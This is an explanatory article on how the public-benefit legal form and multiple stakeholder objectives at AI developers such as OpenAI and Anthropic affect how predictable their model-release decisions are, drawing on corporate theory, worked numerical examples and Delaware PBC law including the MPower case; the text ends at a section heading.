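# How Multiple Stakeholder Objectives Affect the Predictability of AI Developers

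## What it means for an AI developer to have one objective or several

An AI developer is a company that trains large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and decides when to offer them and to whom. Most developers are conventional businesses whose directors are legally accountable mainly to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, have a legal form that requires directors to weigh investors' returns against other people's interests and a public mission. A developer's legal form affects how safe its decisions are and how well outsiders can predict them.

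### One decision and the people it divides

Suppose a developer has finished a model better than anything it now sells. In late testing, the model proves very good at breaking into computer systems, and the company's safeguards stop most, but not all, of the testers' attempts at misuse. The directors can release the model now, delay it for a few months while engineers strengthen the safeguards, or withhold it from the public.

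Real developers often face this choice. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos, was still not widely available and the company was discussing the model's cybersecurity risks with the White House. OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model on 28 September amid security concerns, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

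Whichever option the directors choose, somebody loses. Investors lose sales if a model is delayed. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so an unreleased model earns nothing while many infrastructure costs continue. Investors also lose from an accident, even one at another company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry.

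Customers want the better model soon, except perhaps those whose systems an attacker could target with it. Staff who hold shares gain from a successful launch, but some of them may also have built the safeguards and want more time to work on them. The public could benefit from the model's uses in medicine or productivity, but it bears most of the harm if criminals get hold of the model. A competitor gains a few months if the developer delays the launch.

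### Who decides, and on whose behalf

A company's charter is the founding document it files with a state government. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, it is called the certificate of incorporation. The charter states the company's purpose, the kinds of shares it can issue and the voting rights each kind carries. The board of directors oversees the managers, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and makes or approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in the company's interest rather than their own.

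Shareholders own a company's stock. A stakeholder is anyone who affects or is affected by the company, including investors, staff, users, suppliers and the public. Every shareholder is a stakeholder, but most stakeholders own no shares and have no vote.

Votes matter because they confer control rights, the powers to elect or remove directors and to approve or block major decisions. These powers need not be proportional to a holder's financial stake. In October 2026, Meta approved a new class of non-voting stock that could let its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raise billions of dollars and keep his majority of the votes, according to RTTNews' *Meta Creates Nonvoting Stock To Help Zuckerberg Pay California Billionaire Tax* (2026). At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk controls roughly 85% of the voting power, much of it through shares that carry ten votes each, according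 to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Anthropic gives the power to elect most of its board to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Directors' duties define what they ought to weigh, and control rights determine who the directors are. An agency problem arises when people's own incentives lead them to do something other than what they were appointed to do. For example, a manager whose shares will jump in value on launch day has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably.

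Removing investors does not solve the problem. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), points out that a board that chooses its own successors is hard to hold to account if it strays from its mission through self-dealing, incompetence or a mistaken idea of what the mission requires. The paper is more critical of companies that adopt a public purpose and change nothing else. It argues that such a company can use the public interest as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that its duties and disclosures will do little to stop it.

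### Which interest settles a conflict

In single-objective governance, directors settle conflicts between interests according to one goal, usually long-run value to shareholders. Multi-objective governance requires them to weigh several interests without first reducing them to one measure.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because a conventional company may also serve many stakeholders. It can pay staff well, turn away dangerous customers and spend heavily on safety tests, since resignations, scandals and lawsuits all cost money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein described a norm, strongest in Delaware, that shareholders' returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. But they added that American courts defer to directors' honest and informed decisions under the business judgment rule, which leaves safety-minded managers significant leeway. Still, a conventional company treats other interests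 as means to profit, and its directors can defend spending on safety as good for the business in the long run.

An example with invented figures shows when the two kinds of governance can lead to different decisions. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the developer $2 billion in sales, while releasing now would cost it an expected $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers and cost outsiders an expected $5 billion that nobody could make the company pay. Directors who count only shareholders' value would release the model. A board with several objectives would also count the outsiders' $5 billion, so it may delay even though shareholders would be worse off. It may also release, because a requirement to weigh an interest does not specify how much weight to give it. If the company's own expected loss rose to $3 billion, the form of governance would no longer matter, because directors who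 count only shareholders' value would delay for profit alone and a board with several objectives would very likely delay too.

The sale of Twitter to Musk is a real example of the first case, or close to one. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors with a public benefit to consider could have considered more than the price.

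OpenAI and Anthropic have both become public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware created in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the example of deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system, where directors may weigh the effects on outsiders as well as the returns to stockholders. Anthropic has since warned investors that its board may not resolve such conflicts in their favour, CNA reported. OpenAI's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

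People disagree about how often such conflicts will arise. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the company's founders believed that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. If safety and commercial success always went together, the legal form would never change a decision. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

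### The legal forms in late 2026

SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in 2026 (Reuters, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*), listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June (Tech Times, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. The purposes below come from the companies' charters. The legal forms of Anthropic and SpaceX come from their 2026 filings, and those of the other three companies come from a December 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

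| Developer | Legal form | Public purpose in the charter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under the control of a nonprofit foundation | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |
| Alphabet (parent of Google DeepMind) | Conventional for-profit company, listed | None required |
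| Meta | Conventional for-profit company, listed | None required |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Conventional Texas corporation, listed on Nasdaq | None required |

A company that is not required to have a purpose may still have professed one. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but as ABC News noted, the words had no legal force.

Outsiders can also be wrong about a developer's legal form, and so forecast its conduct from a duty to society that it no longer has. xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. But according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI described itself in court as a benefit corporation from November 2024 to at least May 2025. The institute's July 2025 comparison also listed it as one, more than a year after the change.

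A conventional corporate form also doesn't guarantee that whoever holds the votes cares only about returns. SpaceX's board has tied part of Musk's stock award to a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). The company also warned investors that it might prioritise its plans for data centres in orbit over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Both aims may eventually pay off for shareholders, but a forecaster who expected SpaceX to take the most profitable contract each year would still be wrong.

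### What predictability means

A developer's predictability is how well an informed outsider can say in advance which option it will choose, both now and after its people or pressures change. An informed outsider here has read the developer's charter, securities filings and published safety policies but has no access to the boardroom.

The definition has two parts, and a developer can do well on only one of them. One part is how narrow the range of likely choices is today. In the example of the finished model, the range would be narrow if a forecaster gave 90% to delay, 8% to release and 2% to withholding. A forecast of 40%, 35% and 25% would be little better than a guess.

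The other part is how stable the choice stays when directors, rivals or finances change. The forecaster who gave 90% to delay can ask what odds she would give if three directors left, a competitor launched a similar model, or the company ran short of cash. If she would then give 80% to release, her original forecast holds only while conditions stay the same. Kreps raised this kind of worry about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have grown more careful about dangerous questions, by asking whether competition from less guarded Chinese models will lead the companies to rethink their guardrails. A company under one dominant founder may score high on the first part if the founder's views are well known, but low on the second, because its choices depend on that person staying and not changing his mind.

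Outsiders may forecast a developer's decisions wrongly because they do not know the test results, the state of the safeguards or the size of a rival's lead. That problem has little to do with governance, and better disclosure would fix it. A company's structure mainly affects the remaining uncertainty about how directors will weigh facts that outsiders already know.

A developer's predictability doesn't determine whether its choices are good. A developer that releases every model on the announced date, whatever the test results, is highly predictable and dangerous. One that withholds every model is just as predictable and may deprive patients or small businesses of something useful. Directors who study each case on its merits may make better choices than either and be much harder to predict.

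### Who needs the forecast

Customers need a developer to be predictable because they build on its models. Financial Express reported that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, including more than half of the Fortune 500. A firm that has fitted its software and staff around one model must rebuild quickly if the developer restricts or drops that model. A dispute over what the developer will permit can do similar damage. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Claude after a public clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the use of AI in war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

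Investors in Anthropic stand to lose large sums. The company priced its shares at $83, which made the offering worth about $81 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns through billions. A shareholder who has misjudged how the board will use that patience can sell the shares but has few other remedies, because Anthropic has warned that its structure may make directors hard to replace, according to Jarvis's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (2026).

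An employee who joins a developer because of its caution, and perhaps turns down better pay elsewhere, is predicting that the company will stay cautious for years. If it becomes less cautious, she loses some of what she came for, and she may forfeit unvested shares by leaving.

Regulators who expect restraint from a company that will not show it leave the public without protection. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought that unusual governance might give officials a false sense of security and lead them to exercise less oversight than they should. Regulators can also mistake a careful company for a reckless one and burden it for little gain.

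Developers also use forecasts of their rivals to make their own decisions. A developer that wrongly expects a competitor to launch next month may cut its own tests short to launch first, or it may lose customers by delaying a launch because it wrongly expects the competitor to wait. Some rivals also do business with each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month over three years for computing capacity at a data centre in Tennessee, Semafor reported. SpaceX owns xAI, so one of Anthropic's rivals has an owner with a direct financial interest in what Anthropic's board decides.

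## How unstated trade-offs make a developer's choice harder to forecast

A board that must consider investors, users and safety can know everything about a finished model and still be unsure what to do with it, because the requirement includes no relative weights for the three. Economists and management scholars have argued for decades about whether anyone can run a company well without such weights. Outsiders also cannot forecast a trade-off without some idea of how directors will weigh the three.

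### Jensen's argument for a single score

The financial economist Michael Jensen made the best-known case against giving a company several objectives in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002). His premise was that an organization needs a single measure of success to act purposefully, because a manager must be able to tell whether one option is better than another. With one measure, she can pick the option that scores higher, but with two, she can be sure which is better only when both measures favor the same option.

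Suppose an AI developer tells its managers to maximize both sales and safety. If the launch date that brings in the most sales is not the one that makes the model safest, the managers cannot do both. They have to set a trade-off rate, which is how much of one goal they will give up for the other. They can then use that rate to combine both measures into one score and pick the option that scores highest. Jensen criticized stakeholder theory, the view that managers should run a company for the benefit of everyone it affects, because it lists the parties but does not provide a rate.

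He had the same complaint about the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that can track two dozen measures of performance. He called it "a scorecard that gives no score" and thought it left managers with no principled way to decide, and so made them hard to hold to account.

Jensen's remedy was "enlightened value maximization", in which managers still study what staff, customers and communities want but settle every conflict by choosing the option that adds most to the company's long-run value. A developer that followed this rule would spend another $10 million on safeguards if it expected the spending to add at least that much to its long-run value, and would otherwise keep the money.

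Jensen's argument shows that a purposeful manager needs some way to combine her goals, but a weighted average of investors' returns and public safety would also give her a single score. Jensen accepted that the right score for a division or a lower-level team will generally not be the company's value. Choosing long-run company value for the whole firm therefore needs a separate defense, which is harder to give when much of the harm from a decision falls on outsiders who cannot make the company compensate them.

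The law professor Robert Miller (2025), in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, conceded that "shareholder value" is also vague until someone explains how to compare money now with uncertain money later. Financial economists have developed methods for making that comparison, and directors routinely use them for large investments. Welfare economists study how to rank outcomes that affect many people differently, so boards could in principle use their methods to compare outcomes for stakeholders. Miller accused boards that claim to balance stakeholders' interests of doing no such analysis.

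Jensen and Miller asked whether directors can decide rationally, which is a different question from whether outsiders can predict their decisions. A chief executive with a firm private view of what safety is worth can score her options as Jensen demanded, but outsiders who do not know that view cannot forecast her choice.

### The replies from stakeholder theorists

In *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) responded to Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who had claimed that having more than one objective makes a company difficult, if not impossible, to govern. Freeman and his colleagues argued that a single objective makes governing difficult, because managers have limited information and limited time to think. Managers cannot trace how a new human resources director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price, so a manager told to maximize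 value still has to use her judgment.

Freeman and colleagues also thought that critics exaggerate the conflict between stakeholders, because customers, staff, suppliers and investors must all gain from a company over time or some of them will leave. That threat narrows an AI developer's choices by ruling out options that would drive away most of its engineers or customers. But someone attacked by a criminal who used a released model may never have dealt with the developer, and so would have no business to take elsewhere. Freeman and colleagues noted that unhappy stakeholders may turn to politics instead, but new regulation would probably come too late to affect a particular launch.

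They also described stakeholder theory as a family of views with "many possible normative cores", meaning different answers to what a company is for and what it owes to others, and they cited 3M, Merck and Johnson & Johnson as evidence that these answers vary widely. They saw this variety as a strength, but a forecaster can learn little from a developer's commitment to its stakeholders until she knows which answer the developer has given. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply*, objected that their critics had offered no alternative theory that evidence could support. The objection has some force here, because a theory compatible with releasing, delaying and withholding a model gives no forecast to test.

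The management scholar Ronald Mitchell (2017) answered Jensen more directly in *Managing and Accounting for Multiple Stakeholders*. He pointed to psychology research suggesting that people commonly hold several values they cannot convert into one another, yet still make decisions. He saw no reason to think managers less capable. In his account, the trade-off emerges from a kind of market inside the company, where staff, customers, investors and others bargain over what they will contribute and receive, and managers act as go-betweens.

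If Mitchell is right, outsiders need to know each group's bargaining power to predict a developer's choice, and that power can change quickly. Engineers who want more testing will have more influence when rivals are competing to hire them than when the industry is laying people off. Mitchell considered it an advantage that several objectives allow "a greater range of management decisions", but a forecaster then has more possibilities to consider.

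Mitchell proposed a form of accounting that might help. A company would keep its books somewhat as a partnership does, recording each stakeholder group's share of the gains separately from its share of the ownership. If a developer published such accounts, outsiders could see roughly how it had traded one group's interests against another's. Mitchell doubted that managers would adopt this accounting soon, and he expected the groups to keep renegotiating their shares.

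### An example with three objectives

Suppose the directors and the outsiders agree on how well each option for a finished model serves investors, users and safety, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

| Option | Investors | Users | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Delay | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Withhold | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The directors give each objective a percentage weight and choose the option with the highest weighted sum. If they put 50% on investors, 30% on users and 20% on safety, release scores 7.6, delay 6.5 and withholding 3.1, so they release. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, delay wins with 6.7. With 10%, 20% and 70%, withholding wins with 7.5. The facts are the same in each case, and the directors have weighed all three interests every time.

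An outsider who knows the scores but nothing about the weights might treat every set of weights as equally likely. On that assumption, release ranks first in about 49% of cases, delay in 37% and withholding in 14%.

The percentages are shares of the area of a triangle in which each point is a set of weights and the corners stand for all the weight on investors, on users or on safety. If those three weights are *i*, *u* and *s*, release beats delay when 4*i* + *u* is greater than 6*s*. The line where the two options tie meets one side of the triangle at a safety weight of 1/7 and another at 2/5. It cuts off a smaller triangle around the safety corner with 6/7 × 3/5, or 51%, of the area, which leaves 49% for release. Withholding beats delay when *s* is more than 5/8, in a smaller triangle at the same corner with 3/8 × 3/8, or 14%, of the area. Delay is best in the remaining 37%.

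The same calculation shows how much an outsider could learn from a rough statement of the weights.

| Weight on safety | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Release |
| About 14% to 40% | Release or delay, depending on how the rest is split between investors and users |
| 40% to 62.5% | Delay |
| Above 62.5% | Withhold |

If a developer disclosed only that safety counts for about half of its decision, outsiders could confidently forecast a delay, even though the developer would still have three objectives.

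Removing an objective does not necessarily make the choice easier to forecast either. If the board ignored users and weighed only investors and safety, in unknown proportions, release would score highest in 40% of cases, withholding in 37.5% and delay in 22.5%. This forecast is worse than the one with three objectives because the users' scores had counted heavily against withholding. The uncertainty arises because the board has not stated its trade-off rates.

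Outsiders usually know something about how a developer weighs its objectives from its past choices, so equal likelihood is an extreme assumption. But the example also understates the difficulty of forecasting, because it assumes that a point of safety and a point of investor return are comparable amounts. Miller writes in *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that most economists doubt that comparisons of this kind between people describe any real fact, and many treat them as value judgments. On that view, someone who claims that Jones gets ten times as much from a hot meal as Smith gets from a game of golf is recommending that society trade golf games for meals at ten to one. A developer that publishes its scores without explaining how it set the scales therefore keeps part of its trade-off rate private.

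Miller also pointed out that a board could combine scores in ways other than adding them. It could multiply them, which favors options that do fairly well for everyone, or compare only each option's worst score. With equal weights, all three methods lead to delay in this example. But if better safeguards raised the safety score of an immediate release from 1 to 3, a board that added the scores would release the model, with a total of 21 against 20 for delay. A board that multiplied them would still delay (294 against 240), as would one that compared only the worst scores (6 against 3). To predict the board's choice, outsiders may need to know the formula as well as the weights.

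In *Stakeholder Theory*, Parmar, Freeman and colleagues advised executives who face a trade-off to make it and then start improving it for all sides. Suppose the engineers find a way to offer the model immediately to a group of vetted customers, and this option scores 8 for investors, 7 for users and 7 for safety, at least as good as delay on every count. With the weights unknown, the new option wins in 53% of cases, release in 36% and withholding in 11%. A better compromise makes the forecast a little easier without anyone revealing a trade-off rate, provided outsiders know the compromise exists.

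### Safety floors and priority rules

Directors can also rank the options without a full set of weights. If they consider only investors' returns, they release the model, because release has the highest investor score, 10. If they first reject any option that scores below 5 on safety and then choose the best remaining one for investors, they delay, because release fails the safety test and delay scores 6 for investors while withholding scores 1. If safety has absolute priority, they withhold. In all three cases, an outsider who knows the rule and the scores can forecast the choice with certainty, even though two of the rules involve more than one objective.

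An outsider needs to know more to forecast a decision under some of these rules than under others. With a safety floor, she can be badly wrong about its level and still forecast correctly, because any floor above 1 and no higher than 7 leads to a delay here. But she does need a good estimate of the model's safety score. If release scores 1 and the floor is 5, she can easily tell that release falls below it. If the testers' results put release somewhere between 4.5 and 5.5, the decision depends on how the directors interpret the evidence.

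An absolute priority for safety is simple to apply, but a developer that followed it literally would rarely release anything, since a model that nobody outside the company can use will almost always be safer than one on sale. The developer would soon run out of money, so outsiders might reasonably doubt that any company would keep to the rule. A workable priority rule needs limits, such as a defined class of questions on which safety prevails, and forecasters must then work out which decisions belong to that class. OpenAI's charter contains such a rule for safety and security questions.

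A floor avoids part of this difficulty because the developer can use commercial considerations to choose among the options that pass. But differences in safety above the floor don't affect the choice. An option that scores 5 on safety and 9 for investors would beat one that scores 10 on safety and 8 for investors. Many people would think that a poor decision, even though the floor made it easy to predict.

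### How uncertain a single objective can be

A board that cares only about investors also has to estimate risks. Suppose that releasing the model risks an incident that would leave investors 15 points worse off, and that delaying avoids the risk. If *p* is the probability of the incident, release is worth 10 − 15*p* to investors and delay is worth 6. The two are equal when *p* is about 27%.

An observer who puts *p* at 10% values release at 8.5 and predicts that the board will release. An observer who puts it at 40% values release at 4 and predicts a delay. They agree about the company's objective and may have read the same test results. Neither can easily prove the other wrong, because there is little past data on incidents with new and more capable models.

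How much a company values future money is another source of doubt. Suppose delaying a release costs $2 billion in sales today and protects $3 billion of business five years from now. If directors discount future money at 5% a year, the $3 billion is worth about $2.35 billion today, so they should delay. At 10%, it is worth about $1.86 billion, so they should release. Even a company with one objective has a trade-off rate, in this case between present and future money.

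Outsiders have more help in estimating the discount rate. As Miller described, directors can derive it from a model that links an investment's risk to movements in the wider market, and investors and courts use the same methods. But no market sets a price for a unit of public safety. A board with several objectives must also form a view of *p* and of the future, so leaving the weights unstated usually adds to the uncertainty already present in a conventional company.

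A safety floor can reverse that comparison, making the board with two objectives easier to forecast than the board that serves only investors. Outsiders who don't know *p* cannot tell whether the board that serves only investors will release or delay. But if the board with two objectives must reject any option that scores below 5 on safety, it will delay whether *p* is 10% or 40%, because release scores below 5.

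A company's trade-off rates can also change with its performance. In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) argued that existing theories of how groups inside an organization compete over priorities cannot accurately predict the behavior of organizations with conflicting goals. They proposed that managers shift their attention when results on a goal fall short of their target. Their evidence came from commercial airlines, which must limit what they spend on safety. They described this problem as "how safe can we afford to be?" in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*.

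Gaba and Greve found that after accidents, airlines with low profits changed the makeup of their fleets more than highly profitable ones did, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. The less profitable airlines worried more about survival, and they sold the aircraft models that people regarded as less safe. A forecaster who assumed that poor finances always weaken safety would have made the wrong prediction. An AI developer short of money might behave differently, since a delayed launch would cost it revenue it badly needs. Either way, a trade-off rate inferred from a developer's decisions in a good year may not hold once its finances worsen.

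### When directors disagree and vote

The examples so far treat the board as one person. Real boards have several members, and their majority votes can produce an inconsistent ranking of the options even when each director's own ranking is consistent.

A board's three directors might each rank release, delay and withholding differently. One prefers release, then delay, then withholding. Another prefers delay, then withholding, then release, and the third prefers withholding, then release, then delay. If they vote on two options at a time, release beats delay, delay beats withholding, and withholding beats release, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the board adopts, two of the three directors would prefer the same alternative. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the French mathematician Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century.

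The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the board first votes between release and delay, release wins but then loses to withholding. If it first votes between delay and withholding, delay wins but then loses to release. If it first votes between release and withholding, withholding wins but then loses to delay. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. An outsider who knew every director's ranking would still need to know the agenda to predict the decision.

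A majority cycle requires each option to be some director's last choice, and the director with the ranking CAB puts delay last. No set of weights produces that ranking from the scores in the example, because delay always beats at least one of the other two options, so she must disagree with her colleagues about the facts. Perhaps she thinks that three more months of work would barely improve the safeguards but would give a rival time to take the lead. A cycle therefore cannot occur in this example if directors share the same evidence and differ only in how much they care about each objective. It could occur even if they all wanted the highest return for investors, provided they disagreed enough about risks and rivals.

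The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result, which Miller used against stakeholder theory in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post. With three or more options, no method of combining individuals' rankings into a group ranking always satisfies a short list of mild conditions. One condition is that no single person's ranking always prevails, so a company whose founder holds most of the votes can avoid the problem. Most boards also talk before they vote and often reach agreement, so open cycles are probably rare. The directors' private rankings may still influence which proposals the board considers.

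Replacing one director can make the board easy to predict, even when no objective or legal duty changes. If the director who ranks the options CAB leaves and her successor ranks them ABC, release beats both alternatives whatever the order of the votes.

Miller doubted that a board united behind a particular moral view could last at a listed company, because investors who did not share the view would vote out directors who knowingly gave up returns for it. His argument depends on shareholders choosing the directors, which is only partly true of Anthropic because its trust also chooses directors.

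## What the law requires of directors who must balance interests

Delaware's legislature required PBC directors to balance interests but set no weights, safety floor or priority rule, so each board decides the trade-off. This duty to balance applies to the directors of both OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI's charter adds its own rule for safety questions.

### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on anyone other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, religious or technological, among other kinds, so founders can choose almost any mission.

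For the developer with a finished model, lost sales fall under the first interest. The second covers a hospital whose computers a criminal might use the model to attack. Harm to the hospital may also count under the third if the charter commits the company to developing AI for humanity's benefit.

### The safe harbor

Section 365(b) is a safe harbor for PBC directors. It treats a director who makes a balancing decision as having met her duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

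Suppose the directors release the model. They are informed if they have studied the test results, the likely misuse and the disadvantages of waiting. They are disinterested if none of them has a personal interest that conflicts with the company's, such as owning a firm that is about to sign a large contract for the model. They meet the last condition as long as some sensible person could have approved the release. Directors who delayed or withheld the model after the same preparation would also meet all three conditions.

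Section 365(c) clarifies that a director's shares do not by themselves create a conflict of interest, unless they would do so at a conventional company. A director whose shares will rise sharply on launch day can therefore vote for the launch and keep the safe harbor's protection, so the safe harbor does little to reduce the agency problem.

Section 365(c) also limits the damages directors might owe. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the subsection, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. At a company whose charter includes this protection, directors without a conflict who never balanced anything would probably owe no damages. A shareholder could still ask a court to block the decision,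 because the protection covers only damages.

### What directors must report

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. As CNA noted, the law does not require an independent audit. It also does not require the company to publish the statement, though the company's charter or bylaws can require it.

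A good statement could help a forecaster estimate a developer's trade-off rate. If a developer measured the share of misuse attempts that its safeguards stop, and reported that it had released a model at 97% and held one back at 90%, outsiders could guess that the lowest rate it would accept was between the two. But the board chooses the standards, and it could instead count published research papers, which would be almost useless for predicting its next launch. Statements can also be two years apart, while the leading companies release several models a year.

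### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion when it filed to go public. Two percent of a private company worth that much is about $19.3 billion of stock. OpenAI is still private and was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that valuation, plaintiffs would need about $25 billion of stock.

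In a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so the $2 million figure applies to any company worth more than $100 million. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, about 20,600 shares would meet the threshold, or roughly one in every 650,000 at the $1.3 trillion market value that The Paypers reported. Listing reduced the value of the minimum stake by a factor of nearly 10,000.

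Users and the public cannot sue under this provision, no matter how much they spend on the company's products or are harmed by them. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit rules also do not give directors a duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the mission or is affected by the company's conduct.

A safety charity with $2 million to invest could buy enough Anthropic stock to meet the threshold, since a shareholder's motives don't matter under section 367. It would have to buy the stock in advance, because a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. An investor who thinks the board has been too cautious has the same right to sue.

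### The rescue of MPower

For years after Delaware created PBCs, its judges almost never had to interpret the duties of PBC directors. Etsy cited the resulting uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017, CNA reported. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, issued the first decision on those duties on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Nathan Cook, a judge on the court, issued the decision in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

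The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in North America. It had made more than $600 million in loans and seemed to be on its way to profitability in late 2024. But its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and its attempt to raise money by selling shares had failed.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, owned 25.5% of MPower's common stock and held nearly $109 million of its debt, and Tilden Park had two designees on MPower's board. On 20 January the firms offered MPower $15 million. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a term letting them convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in MPower's previous funding round, in July 2021. Full conversion would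 raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85% and leave the other shareholders with about 15%.

The board approved the proposal on 31 January but kept the right to look for other offers. Tilden Park's designees did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser. They told the adviser to look for a similar sum on terms that would dilute the other stockholders much less. Interested investors had from 6 to 15 March to examine MPower's records and submit offers. A group of existing stockholders also proposed to raise $20 million, but the adviser turned them down.

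MPower's own lawyer and its chief executive wanted stockholders to vote on the deal, but one of Tilden Park's designees objected. In mid-March, stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a stockholder vote. MPower borrowed about $28 million, and the two firms gained the right to appoint seven directors and to block new shares, new debt, mergers and changes of management.

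Stockholders with nearly 30% of MPower sued the committee in August 2025 and accused the two firms of helping it breach its duties. Cook dismissed the case before trial and barred the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. The court's record did not show whether the firms had converted their debt by then.

### Revlon and the sale of a company

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case about selling control of a company. Simmerman and colleagues explained that, under *Revlon*, directors of a conventional company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and courts examine how they ran the sale more closely than they examine most decisions.

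Suppose one buyer offers $100 billion for an AI developer and plans to drop most of the developer's safety testing, while another offers $90 billion and would keep the testing. If both offers are equally likely to close, the board of a conventional corporation that has decided to sell must accept the $100 billion offer.

Cook asked whether *Revlon* sets the goal directors must pursue or how strictly judges must review their decisions. Earlier Delaware decisions had treated it as doing both. Cook concluded that *Revlon* cannot require PBC directors to seek the highest price, because section 365(a) requires them to balance the price against other interests. The directors in the example could therefore accept $90 billion.

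Cook thought the second rule might still apply in a changed form. Judges look closely at sales of control because greed and other motives can improperly influence directors and their advisers, and a public mission does not remove those motives. Under the possible new test, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a court might ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests within a range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether the test applied, but he said in a footnote that the plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under it too.

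### Why the safe harbor covered the committee

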